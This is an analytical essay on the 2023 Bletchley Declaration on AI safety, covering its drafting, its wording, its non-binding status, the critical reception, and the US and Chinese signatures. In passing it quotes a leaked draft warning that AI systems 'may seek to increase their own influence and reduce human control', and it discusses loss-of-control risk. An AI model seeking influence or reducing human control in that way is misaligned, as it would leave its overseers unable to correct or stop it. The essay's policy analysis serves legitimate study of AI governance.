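# The Bletchley Declaration of 2023: was it a diplomatic breakthrough or an empty text?

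## How the declaration came about and what it says

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the first AI Safety Summit. The British government hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Its best-known sentence is a warning that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Opinions on the declaration's worth split at once. A week later the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, credited British officials with "a major diplomatic breakthrough", while the trade magazine ITPro, in *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, called the text well-intentioned but "apparently non-binding".

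### From ChatGPT to a summit

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became British prime minister. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. Most earlier AI products did one job, such as recommending videos, but ChatGPT could write, program and answer questions on almost anything. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how British policy responded. In March 2023 Sunak's government published a "pro-innovation" white paper on AI, in which it called specific rules for the large models behind such products "premature". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence open letter whose signatories wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and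 Anthropic endorsed the letter. They also met Sunak that month and, according to Ritchie and colleagues, argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* gave its purpose as to "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks". By the autumn the aim was softer. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, listed five objectives, the first of which was a shared understanding of the risks. Officials also narrowed the subject to two kinds of danger: misuse by people with bad intentions and loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and the automation of jobs mainly to national governments and existing international bodies.

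In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) set out the British position on 26 October. He quoted the extinction letter, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet. He said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", and questioned how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He proposed to build up the government's own ability to test AI models, and to push at Bletchley for a first international statement on the risks. The host therefore wanted a statement but not rules, which largely explains the document that came out.

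About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners spent the first day in roundtables on different risks. On the second day, leaders and their deputies met AI developers and civil society representatives.

### Negotiating the text

The British government published the declaration on the first day, so the delegates can hardly have written it in the roundtables. The bargaining came earlier. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened formal talks in early September, and Sunak's two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began discussions with governments and AI companies. By 25 September, Stacey and Milmo (2023) were reporting in *No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation* that British officials were touring the world to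 seek consensus on a joint statement. In the trade press, Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit* reported that Sunak's advisers were travelling to China, the EU and the United States to settle the communiqué.

A draft dated 16 October leaked to Bloomberg, along with a document that gave 25 October as the target for final wording. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted passages from the draft in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable...*. The final text still refers to catastrophic harm, but attributes it to "the most significant capabilities" of AI models rather than "the most dangerous capabilities", and "potentially dangerous" became "potentially harmful". The draft also said that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", which the final text replaced with a phrase about "unintended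 issues of control". The call for "clear evaluation metrics" became one for "appropriate" metrics. Nearly all of these changes soften the wording, but the two versions do not show who asked for them.

### The declaration, passage by passage

The full text, on the UK government's page *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is ten paragraphs long. The countries begin by saying that AI could improve "human wellbeing, peace and prosperity", and that people should design and use it in a way that is safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". They mention health, education, food security, science, clean energy and the climate as areas where it could help.

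The countries next address the everyday risks of AI, which is already in use in housing, employment, transport and justice. They list human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the issues that need attention, add the danger of deceptive AI-generated content, and describe all of these issues as "critically important". Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing the Future of GenAI* that every item except deceptive content had already featured in earlier agreements, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The countries welcome other bodies' work on these risks but plan nothing specific themselves.

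The fourth paragraph made the declaration famous. It covers frontier AI, meaning "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The countries also include some narrow AI (systems built for a single purpose) if it could cause harm. The definition depends on the word "today", which is usually read as the time when a model is being assessed, so that only the few best models at that time qualify. A great many later models would qualify if it meant November 2023, and the countries did not say which they meant.

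They then name two sources of danger, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it, so the second phrase covers systems that act against the wishes of their makers or users without anybody having planned it. The countries explain that the capabilities of these models are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They are especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation.

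The declaration then says there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the models' most significant capabilities. The word "unintentional" means that the governments did not confine the possibility of catastrophe to terrorists and criminals. But they attached no probability or date to it. The declaration does not mention superintelligence, military uses or extinction, although Sunak had quoted the extinction letter six days before. The countries conclude only that a deeper understanding of the risks and of possible actions against them is "especially urgent", and do not call for the actions themselves.

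In the fifth paragraph, the countries turn to cooperation, arguing that many AI risks cross borders. They say countries "should consider" the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. "Pro-innovation" was the British government's own slogan for its AI policy, so the host's influence is easy to see here. On frontier AI, the countries resolve to work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". In the next paragraph, they support helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

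In a paragraph on the companies, the countries say that those developing unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for keeping them safe, including through safety testing and evaluations, which are structured checks of what a model can do. The countries also encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. They do not say whom the companies would answer to, or what would happen to a company that did no testing.

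The agenda for future work has two points:

- identifying shared risks and building a common scientific understanding of them, and keeping that understanding up to date as AI improves;
- building "respective risk-based policies" in each country, together with more transparency from companies, evaluation metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise.

"Respective" means that each country makes its own policy, and none promised a common one. The countries close by resolving to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to continue a global dialogue. They also "look forward to meeting again in 2024", which is the only date in the body of the text.

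### How much the words bind

Diplomats choose verbs with care, and those in the declaration fall into a fairly clear order, from the strongest to the weakest.

| Wording | Times used | What the countries attached to it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| resolve | 4 | working together, more cooperation on frontier risks, the research network, the dialogue | a stated intention about their own conduct |
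| will focus on | 1 | the two-point agenda | a direction for the work, with no result promised |
| affirm, reaffirm | 6 | AI should be safe; developers have a strong responsibility | a shared opinion |
| recognise, note, welcome | 7 | the need to act now, the risk of deceptive content, the work of other bodies | an acknowledgement |
| encourage | 1 | openness about safety plans | a request to others, mainly companies |

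The declaration uses even the word "resolve" only for cooperation, research and talk. The one time this extends to the word "act", the declaration puts "as appropriate" before it. "Appropriate" appears nine times in ten paragraphs, counting "context-appropriate". The countries also say twice that policies may depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which leaves each government to decide what, if anything, it has to change at home.

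The declaration puts no specific duty on any government or company. It sets no threshold, such as a level of capability or computing power, above which a model needs extra checks. It provides no money, sets no deadline apart from the hope of meeting in 2024, creates no inspector or secretariat to verify anything, and imposes no penalty. Such measures were conceivable at the time. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order which, as Ritchie and colleagues describe it, required American developers of systems more advanced than any then existing to report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

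Participants at Bletchley also raised stronger ideas, which the British chair recorded. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another proposal was to presume models dangerous until proved safe, with "gates" to pass before release. A third was for governments to test models during training. The participants put off all three ideas to later summits.

### Legal status, signatures and the number of countries

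The declaration is a political declaration, meaning that it expresses governments' shared intentions without creating legal duties. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law. Whether a text counts as one depends largely on what the parties intended, which is judged mainly from its wording. British drafters reserve "shall" for binding obligations. The word appears nowhere in the declaration, and neither "agree" nor "commit" appears in its ten paragraphs. The text also lacks the usual treaty provisions on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. A government that ignores it breaks no law, but other governments, legislators and campaigners can quote its own words against it.

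At the same time, the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, was negotiating an actual treaty on AI. Britain and other countries at the summit welcomed that work.

Ministers said the declaration was signed, but most likely they meant "agreed", and no physical signing took place. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that "every single nation represented" had signed, and the ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes the declaration as "signed by 28 governments". But the published text has no signature block, only a list under the words "The countries represented were". The UK government's press release of 1 November, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), refers to countries "endorsing" the text, while Donelan spoke in it of an agreement "signed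 by attendees". Physical signatures would have made no legal difference. The leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of East–West promises on security and human rights, and that was not a treaty either.

The number of participants also varies from source to source. The list has 29 names: 28 countries, including Britain, and the European Union. Six of the countries are EU members: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. One line of the press release mistakenly counts the EU among the 28. Ritchie and colleagues give 27 countries in attendance in one place and 29 signatories in another. The first figure matches the list if the host is left out, and the second if the EU is counted. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

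### What else came out of the summit

Several other documents and promises date from the same fortnight. They have different authors and supporters, and none of them is part of the declaration.

- In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of 2 November, ten countries, the EU and ten named companies or company divisions backed testing of new models before and after release; China was not among them.
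- All the countries present welcomed a "State of the Science" report, later the International AI Safety Report, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its chair.
- Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks.
- Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their safety policies on 27 October.
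- South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France to host the next in-person one a year later.
- Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa.
- The British chair published summaries of the discussions, including the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) on the first day's roundtables, on its own responsibility.

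Commentators often confused the declaration with the separate statement on safety testing. The Carnegie Endowment, for instance, credited "twenty-eight governments and leading AI companies" with a joint commitment to test advanced models before release. That commitment was in the safety-testing statement, which ten countries backed. In his closing speech, Sunak said that every nation present had agreed the statement on risks, whereas the deal on testing was between "like-minded governments and AI companies".

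## The dispute over the wording: a shared warning or no commitments

Most verdicts on the declaration date from November 2023. They differ on whether it committed anyone to anything, whether it dealt with the right risks, and who had shaped it. Many judged the whole summit, and some were written before the text came out, so each complaint is worth checking against the declaration's ten paragraphs.

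### Commitments

Martha Bennett, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Forrester, told The Next Web (2023) and ITPro that the declaration "isn't going to have any real impact on how AI is regulated". She thought there was more substance in the EU's AI Act (then still under negotiation), President Biden's executive order, and a new code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, drew a similar contrast in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*. He said Biden's order created binding requirements under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, while the countries at Bletchley only "encourage" companies to be open. Trager thought voluntary regulation "very likely to be insufficient". In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on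 the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Mercedes Bunz complained that the countries reminded companies of their responsibility but gave them no framework to follow.

These critics describe the text correctly, but their comparisons are weaker. The G7 code was more detailed, but it was also voluntary. The AI Act did become law in 2024. The executive order bound only companies under American jurisdiction, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. No single government can revoke the declaration, though it commits its signatories to very little.

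In Britain, the demand for binding rules came from the Labour opposition, which faced an election by January 2025. Lloyd (2023), in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*, reported a promise by Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, that Labour would make companies report before they trained models above a certain level of capability and would put their safety tests under independent oversight. Kyle called Sunak an "inaction man". But Sunak had already conceded at the closing press conference that binding rules would probably be necessary, and argued only that voluntary agreements were quicker. The two men mostly disagreed about timing. The declaration left each country to make its own policy, so it did not prevent Kyle's plan.

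Defenders of the text did not claim it was strong. Meyer's Fortune article, *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (2023), said that few firm commitments were to be expected from the first declaration of its kind, and from a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals". Bennett made the same point as a criticism, saying that the countries would never have agreed to a text with any meaningful detail on regulation. A blog post from her employer, Forrester, *UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success And A Missed Opportunity* (2023), credited the blandness with getting China, the United States and the EU to sign the same text. Critics and defenders therefore largely agreed that more detail would have meant fewer signatures, but they differed on whether the result was worth having.

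Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the declaration. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he admitted that it was thin on detail, but said the word "summit" had raised false hopes of leaders haggling until 4am over a binding text. Bletchley was "more a conference than a summit", he wrote, and the alternative "was not a better summit" but nothing at all. This is a fair reply to people who expected a treaty, but it is less convincing as a defence of the wording, because a smaller group of countries could have backed a more specific text. Ten countries and the EU did so the next day in the safety-testing statement, although it did not bind them either.

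Gill dismissed the declaration itself as "warm words" in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Gill still counted the summit a success, because two weeks earlier the whole package, including the safety institute and scientific report, would have seemed at the upper end of what was plausible.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether a shared warning is worth anything by itself. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) called the agreement of countries from Kenya to China on the potential for catastrophe "an important step forward", and said the test would be cooperation on concrete governance. He runs a Cambridge research programme on the risks of advanced AI, so the governments were endorsing a concern of his own field. The philosopher Carissa Véliz wrote in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts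 comment on the outcomes* (2023) that "agreeing that AI is risky is no progress", because researchers had known it for years. She said the summit would succeed if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement, and fail if it left only "a toothless and vague declaration" and some nice photographs.

Véliz is right that nobody learned anything new from the text, but governments issue joint statements to put themselves on record, not to inform researchers. No comparable group of governments had put itself on record about catastrophic risk from AI before. Trager seems to have moved towards this view. On 1 November he stressed the missing roadmap, but by the end of the summit he called the consensus on security risks "probably the most important achievement", while repeating that the hard work on standards remained.

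### Present harms and distant dangers

City A.M.'s *'Doom mongering' Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope* took its headline from Lewis Liu, head of the machine-learning start-up Eigen Technologies, who said the sentence about catastrophic harm rested on "a deeply flawed analysis" and echoed the lobbying of OpenAI and its peers. Forrester complained in its blog post that the declaration overemphasised "far-out, potentially apocalyptic scenarios" and had nothing of substance on today's problems, such as wrongful arrests and revenge porn. In PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, Amnesty International researchers David Nolan and Hajira Maryam welcomed the references to human rights but feared they were "mere lip service", because the countries did not mention their existing obligations under international human rights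 law.

Two civil society letters that often appear alongside these criticisms are not about the declaration. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, announced the larger one on 30 October, two days before the declaration came out. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it, including Amnesty and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. They objected to a summit about remote risks when people already faced harms such as "being fired from your job by algorithm" or being unfairly profiled for a loan. CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) followed on 1 November, signed by seven organisations and five individuals who were at Bletchley. They asked governments to enforce existing laws first, then to add mandatory independent testing, legal liability and sanctions. One of the seven was the Centre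 for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, so at least one signatory took those risks seriously.

The "doom" in the declaration is modest, since only one sentence mentions catastrophe, well after the benefits and the everyday risks. Rashik Parmar, head of BCS, the British professional body for IT, found the text more positive about AI than many had expected. The complaint about neglect is stronger. In the UK government's published text, the word "frontier" appears eight times, while "bias" and "privacy" appear once each. In Oxford Sparks' *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023), Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, named mass job automation, discrimination, disinformation, environmental costs and the disruption of intellectual property law as the urgent risks. Of these, the declaration mentions only disinformation,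 unless "bias mitigation" counts as a reference to discrimination. Amnesty's point also holds, because the text refers to human rights three times but never mentions the treaties that protect them.

The two-point agenda for future work is also entirely about frontier AI. Present harms got less attention than future ones, but the countries promised almost no concrete action on either.

Some critics who had expected worse were relieved. Amba Kak, who attended both days, directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She told Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, that the scope seemed to have widened late on to include nearer-term risks. She understood the declaration to mean that these risks needed to be addressed and were "not disconnected from the long-term". Jack Stilgoe of University College London,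 another critic of the focus on existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*.

Two Oxford professors described the scope of "safety" in opposite ways in the same collection of comments. John Tasioulas thought the declaration stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Brent Mittelstadt thought the summit had defined it narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. Tasioulas's description fits the opening paragraphs and Mittelstadt's is closer to the agenda, although the declaration mentions neither existential risk nor terrorism. Mittelstadt worried more that governments would use the need for research on frontier AI as an excuse not to regulate systems whose harms were already well known. That concern fits the British government,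 which argued that it should understand the technology before legislating. It applies much less to the EU, which signed the same text and carried on with the AI Act.

From the other side, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *On the UK Summit*, regretted that the declaration "neglected existential risk", and wrote that "catastrophic" was weaker than "existential or extinction" but "will have to do". He still called the summit a success, mainly because two more summits would follow. A spokesperson for PauseAI, a group that protested outside the gates, told The Oxford Scientist that anything short of a ban on building superintelligence was not good enough. Participants at the summit went further in discussion than the countries did in the declaration. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries 1 November* (2023), one group found too little evidence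 to rule out an existential threat from future systems, and raised the possibility of a pause in some frontier development.

### Who shaped the text

Kak was relieved about the scope but not about the guest list. "There has been a complete industry capture of this conversation," she told Perrigo. By capture she meant that companies set the terms of a debate about how to regulate them and end up with rules that protect their position. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) argued to the assembled leaders and executives that a few firms control the computing power, data and talent that large models need, so a policy built around ever larger models strengthens those firms. Liu had a similar but more commercial worry, that big companies would use safety rules to squeeze out start-ups and open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

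The declaration's vocabulary offers some support. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* pointed out that "frontier AI" echoes the name of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that July. The Forum defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks, which is also very close to the declaration's definition. Companies had access when it mattered, too, since Sunak's representatives were talking to them while sounding out governments in September. In the declaration, the countries say nothing about market power, competition or liability.

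Other evidence weighs against the charge that the industry captured the process. Companies disagreed with one another. Martin recalled that Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to Bletchley to argue for a more optimistic view. If OpenAI and its peers were pushing for alarming language, as Liu believed, they had little success, because the wording grew milder between the leaked October draft and the final text. Felipe Thomaz, an Oxford marketing professor, wrote that the American order and Sunak's announcement required companies to get government approval before releasing products, but neither did. A captured process would produce a text without duties for companies, but 28 governments with very different laws could also all accept such a text, so the wording alone cannot prove Kak's charge.

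Complaints about representation were easier to verify. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the nonprofit REAL ML who lives in Bangalore, asked Perrigo why a "truly global conversation" had mostly American and British civil society in the room. She added that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Amnesty's researchers wrote that no human rights groups were present, and Kate Bell of the TUC said working people were not represented. Yet the British Foreign Policy Group's *AI Safety Summit a new era for global tech governance* (2023) praised the summit's "determination to include all the relevant stakeholders". The think tank was referring to governments rather than the campaigners Marda had in mind. Those governments came from six continents but were a small minority of the world's. A few days later Ó hÉigeartaigh warned, in the University of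 Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, against leaving AI to a club of rich countries whose decisions the rest of the world has to live with.

A better guest list would not have changed the declaration, however, because governments had settled the wording before the discussions began. The guest list affected the discussions and the British chair's summaries of them. A more relevant complaint about the text would concern who was heard in September and October.

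Journalists had even less access. UKTN, a British technology news site, reported that the organisers confined the press to a media centre in a separate building, and that reporters who left it without permission and a government chaperone risked a challenge from security or police. The site contrasted this with the declaration's four mentions of transparency. (There are three, and two of them concern what companies should disclose.)

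Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, was much happier with the guest list. "I think the U.K. has done something really phenomenal here," he told Perrigo, praising the number of senior people from government and industry. He wanted powerful people to take the danger seriously, and many of them had come. Kak, who wanted people without a financial interest to have more say, objected to more or less the same guest list because it included few of them. Leahy called the summit "the kind of place where the groundwork gets laid" and did not claim that it had made policy.

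### Can a text without legal force change behaviour?

Leahy's remark about groundwork depends on an old argument about soft law, meaning standards that governments endorse without a legal duty to follow them. Officials can dismiss a risk as the worry of a few campaigners until their government signs a text that makes addressing it official policy, at least on paper. Civil servants can then ask for staff and money to deal with the risk, and opponents can quote the text when the government does nothing. Sunak had a similar aim. Computer Weekly reported before the summit that he wanted the joint statement to create a shared understanding as a basis for future action.

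Within a day of the declaration, Kyle argued that Sunak, as a prime minister who had warned of risks that "could end our way of life", could not then refuse to hurry. A year later, as technology secretary, Kyle promised a law to make the voluntary agreements on testing binding, according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, which reposted a Financial Times report. But neither the argument nor the promise depended on the declaration, because the first used Sunak's own warnings and the second built on the companies' testing agreement.

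The usual objection is that a promise that requires nothing of a government tells us little about what it will do. A non-binding text may even replace a binding one. Nolan and Maryam of Amnesty asked whether the summit was "yet another distraction", and alleged that Britain and the United States were then trying to keep private companies out of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, does let each government choose whether to apply the main obligations to companies or deal with companies through other measures. If their account is right, two leading supporters of the declaration were weakening a binding text around the same time.

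The best evidence that the declaration had an effect would be a government or company that changed its plans after November 2023 and cited it as a reason, or signatories that acted sooner than similar countries that didn't sign. A mention in the preamble of a later document is weak evidence, because officials often add such mentions to decisions they have already made. Policies announced before the declaration are not evidence. That rules out Biden's executive order and the British AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced on 26 October. The argument would be weaker if signatories dropped the warning once it became inconvenient, or cited their signature as a reason to delay legislation.

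The OECD's AI Principles show what a non-binding text on AI can do with more time. Forty-two countries adopted them in May 2019, and a month later the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. They cover matters such as transparency and accountability. Their clearest effect was on how the EU's AI Act, a binding law, defines an AI system. The European Commission's 2021 draft used a list of techniques, but legislators replaced it with a definition very close to the OECD's. The Act's preamble explains that the definition should align with the work of international organisations. It is much harder to show that the principles made any company's AI fairer or safer.

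The OECD also has the advantage of a permanent staff, and since 2020 it has run a public observatory that tracks what governments do about AI. The Bletchley Declaration came with little more than a plan to meet again, though Martin thought that this "really matters", because bureaucracies work to deadlines.

The declaration's description of frontier AI may have a small parallel in the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". The act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is nearly the declaration's phrase. EU negotiators reached their deal on the act about five weeks after the summit. But the Frontier Model Forum had used similar words since July, so the negotiators may not have taken theirs from Bletchley.

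## What the American and Chinese signatures were worth

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models. A warning about frontier AI that either government had not signed would have missed a large part of the industry, so most of the case for calling the declaration a breakthrough depends on both having signed. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives, made that case to MPs a week later, saying that the countries behind the text held a majority of the world's population and economic output and included "for the first time, the US and China" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Ritchie and colleagues also call the declaration a landmark, the first joint commitment on global AI risk by all the leading AI nations.

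The United States and China had both endorsed international texts on AI before Bletchley. Both backed the G20's AI principles in 2019, and in February 2023 both endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI at a conference in The Hague. Neither text was about general-purpose models causing a catastrophe, and the Bletchley Declaration seems to have been the first on that subject that both countries endorsed.

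### Britain's invitation to China

The invitation came at a bad time. In October 2022 the Biden administration had barred China from buying the most advanced computing chips, which developers need to train the largest models. It tightened those rules on 17 October 2023, two weeks before the summit.

Britain first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", according to a Financial Times report from September 2023 that Today in the Markets reposted. By then ministers were defending a wider guest list. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the newspaper, "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China." He admitted the government was still working out what China's participation would involve.

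Much of the opposition to inviting China came from Sunak's own party. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts that his predecessor Liz Truss wrote to ask him to reconsider the invitation and work with allies instead. Ritchie and colleagues write that Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, but that nobody was sure Beijing would accept. Sunak defended the decision in his speech of 26 October, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. He therefore accepted some political damage in seeking China's signature before he knew whether he would get it.

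### What the two governments wanted

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. He told the opening session that countries had equal rights to develop and use AI whatever their size, and offered to work with others on a framework for governing it. Two weeks earlier, President Xi Jinping had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative on similar lines. In it, China called for AI to stay under human control but also objected to "exclusive groups" and to barriers in the AI supply chain, a clear reference to the chip rules.

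China got part of this at Bletchley. The declaration has passages on helping developing countries and respecting national circumstances, but none on export controls. Beijing also got a seat at the first AI safety summit, which may have mattered more to it than anything in the text. Its complaint about chips has not gone away. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) criticise export controls as zero-sum thinking and want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Ó hÉigeartaigh is the Cambridge researcher who praised the declaration in 2023.

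Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, whose department enforced the chip controls, said that countries could compete hard and still look for common solutions. At the summit she announced an American AI safety institute, and Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* reported that Britain had agreed a partnership with it. Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke in London on the first day and joined the leaders at Bletchley on the second. In her speech she argued that harms such as a faulty algorithm cutting off a pensioner's health cover were existential for the people affected, and that America could build a global consensus on AI as no other country could.

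The Biden administration issued an executive order on AI, announced a new institute and gave a speech of its own in the same week as the declaration. It seemed more interested in leading on AI policy than in the British text, which imposed no duties on anyone and so did not constrain American plans.

### The testing session on the second day

China did not join the safety-testing statement of 2 November, and Reuters at first reported that Chinese representatives were not included in the second day's talks. China's science ministry corrected this a day later. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that Thursday, although he did not appear in the group photograph and Britain had not listed him as a participant.

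Clifford told MPs that the confusion arose because there were two meetings on the second day. Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, including China, which produced the agreement on a scientific report. Sunak chaired the other, on testing, for "like-minded countries" only. Clifford said the organisers had always intended this and that there had been "no disagreement" with Beijing. Dowden had hinted at the arrangement on the first day, when he told Bloomberg TV that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions.

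Britain never asked China to sign the testing statement, so China did not refuse to. That account comes from an organiser who had a strong reason to make the summit look harmonious, but it fits Dowden's remark. China's ministry did not contradict it, and referred questions about the arrangements to the British.

Clifford explained the split mainly by jurisdiction. Chinese AI companies had no customers in the West, he said, and Western ones had none in China, so the two groups were "in two separate universes". This can't be the whole explanation, because Western companies had plenty of users in India, Brazil and Kenya, and those countries were not in the session either. His other reason, that such intrusive testing needed shared values and a history of security cooperation, explains the list of participants much better. According to the UK government's text of the statement, the participants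 planned to work with governments that had "aligned interests".

Clifford also told the MPs that China's rules for its AI companies were stricter than anything in the West, partly because of censorship. He thought China was unlikely ever to join the same testing regime, though the standards might converge. Within a day, the summit had reached the limit of what Britain thought it could do with China, which was to agree that AI models might be dangerous but not to test each other's.

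### Carnegie's verdict

The phrase "a major diplomatic breakthrough" comes from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Cuéllar (2023) was open about his connection to the event in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*. Carnegie attended the closed final session with Sunak and Harris, and its staff had helped the British with parts of the summit. They had also argued for a testing commitment, an AI institute and an international panel of scientists, the three results he went on to praise. He was therefore partly judging his own organisation's work, though that does not make him wrong.

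His mistake in crediting the testing commitment to 28 governments weakens his argument as well as getting the number wrong. He wrote that Britain had "enticed" China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign it, and presented this as evidence of a major achievement, but none of the four is on the official list. The ten countries listed are the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, nearly all of them American allies. Getting those governments to cooperate on security is useful but not very surprising.

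A fair amount of Cuéllar's case holds up. The safety institutes and the plans for further summits were real, and China did back the scientific report, which he ranked above the testing commitment. He also valued the contacts between ministers, many of whom were meeting for the first time. But his claim that rival powers had accepted a check on their companies' models does not hold up, and it was the only item in his account that would have deserved the word "breakthrough" on its own. His article does not mention the Bletchley Declaration by name, so people who quote the phrase as a verdict on the declaration are reading too much into it.

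Others made a more modest case that does not depend on the error. In the University of Oxford's collection of comments, John Tasioulas called bringing China into the discussion "perhaps the biggest achievement of the summit", although he thought the declaration itself might be largely symbolic. Robert Trager credited Britain with creating a broad forum when it could have copied the G7. But Keegan McBride, who studies AI and government, thought the G7's own AI process and Biden's order had undercut the summit, and that the declaration was "unlikely to amount to much".

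### Who signed the later texts

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but they signed a summit declaration together at only one of the next three summits. This suggests that their joint signature in 2023 did not mark a lasting change.

| Text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | yes | yes | yes |
| Safety-testing statement, November 2023 | yes | not invited | yes |
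| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | yes | no | yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | yes | no | yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | no | yes | no |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | yes | yes | yes |

China's absence from the Seoul Declaration is weak evidence of a retreat, though commentators often cite it, because the leaders' meeting there was for the same group as the testing session. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the declaration, lists the same ten countries and the EU. The ministers' statement the next day is better evidence, because Chinese representatives took part in that meeting but China did not join the 27 countries and the EU in backing the statement. It was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, with plans to work on thresholds for severe risks. One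 Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.

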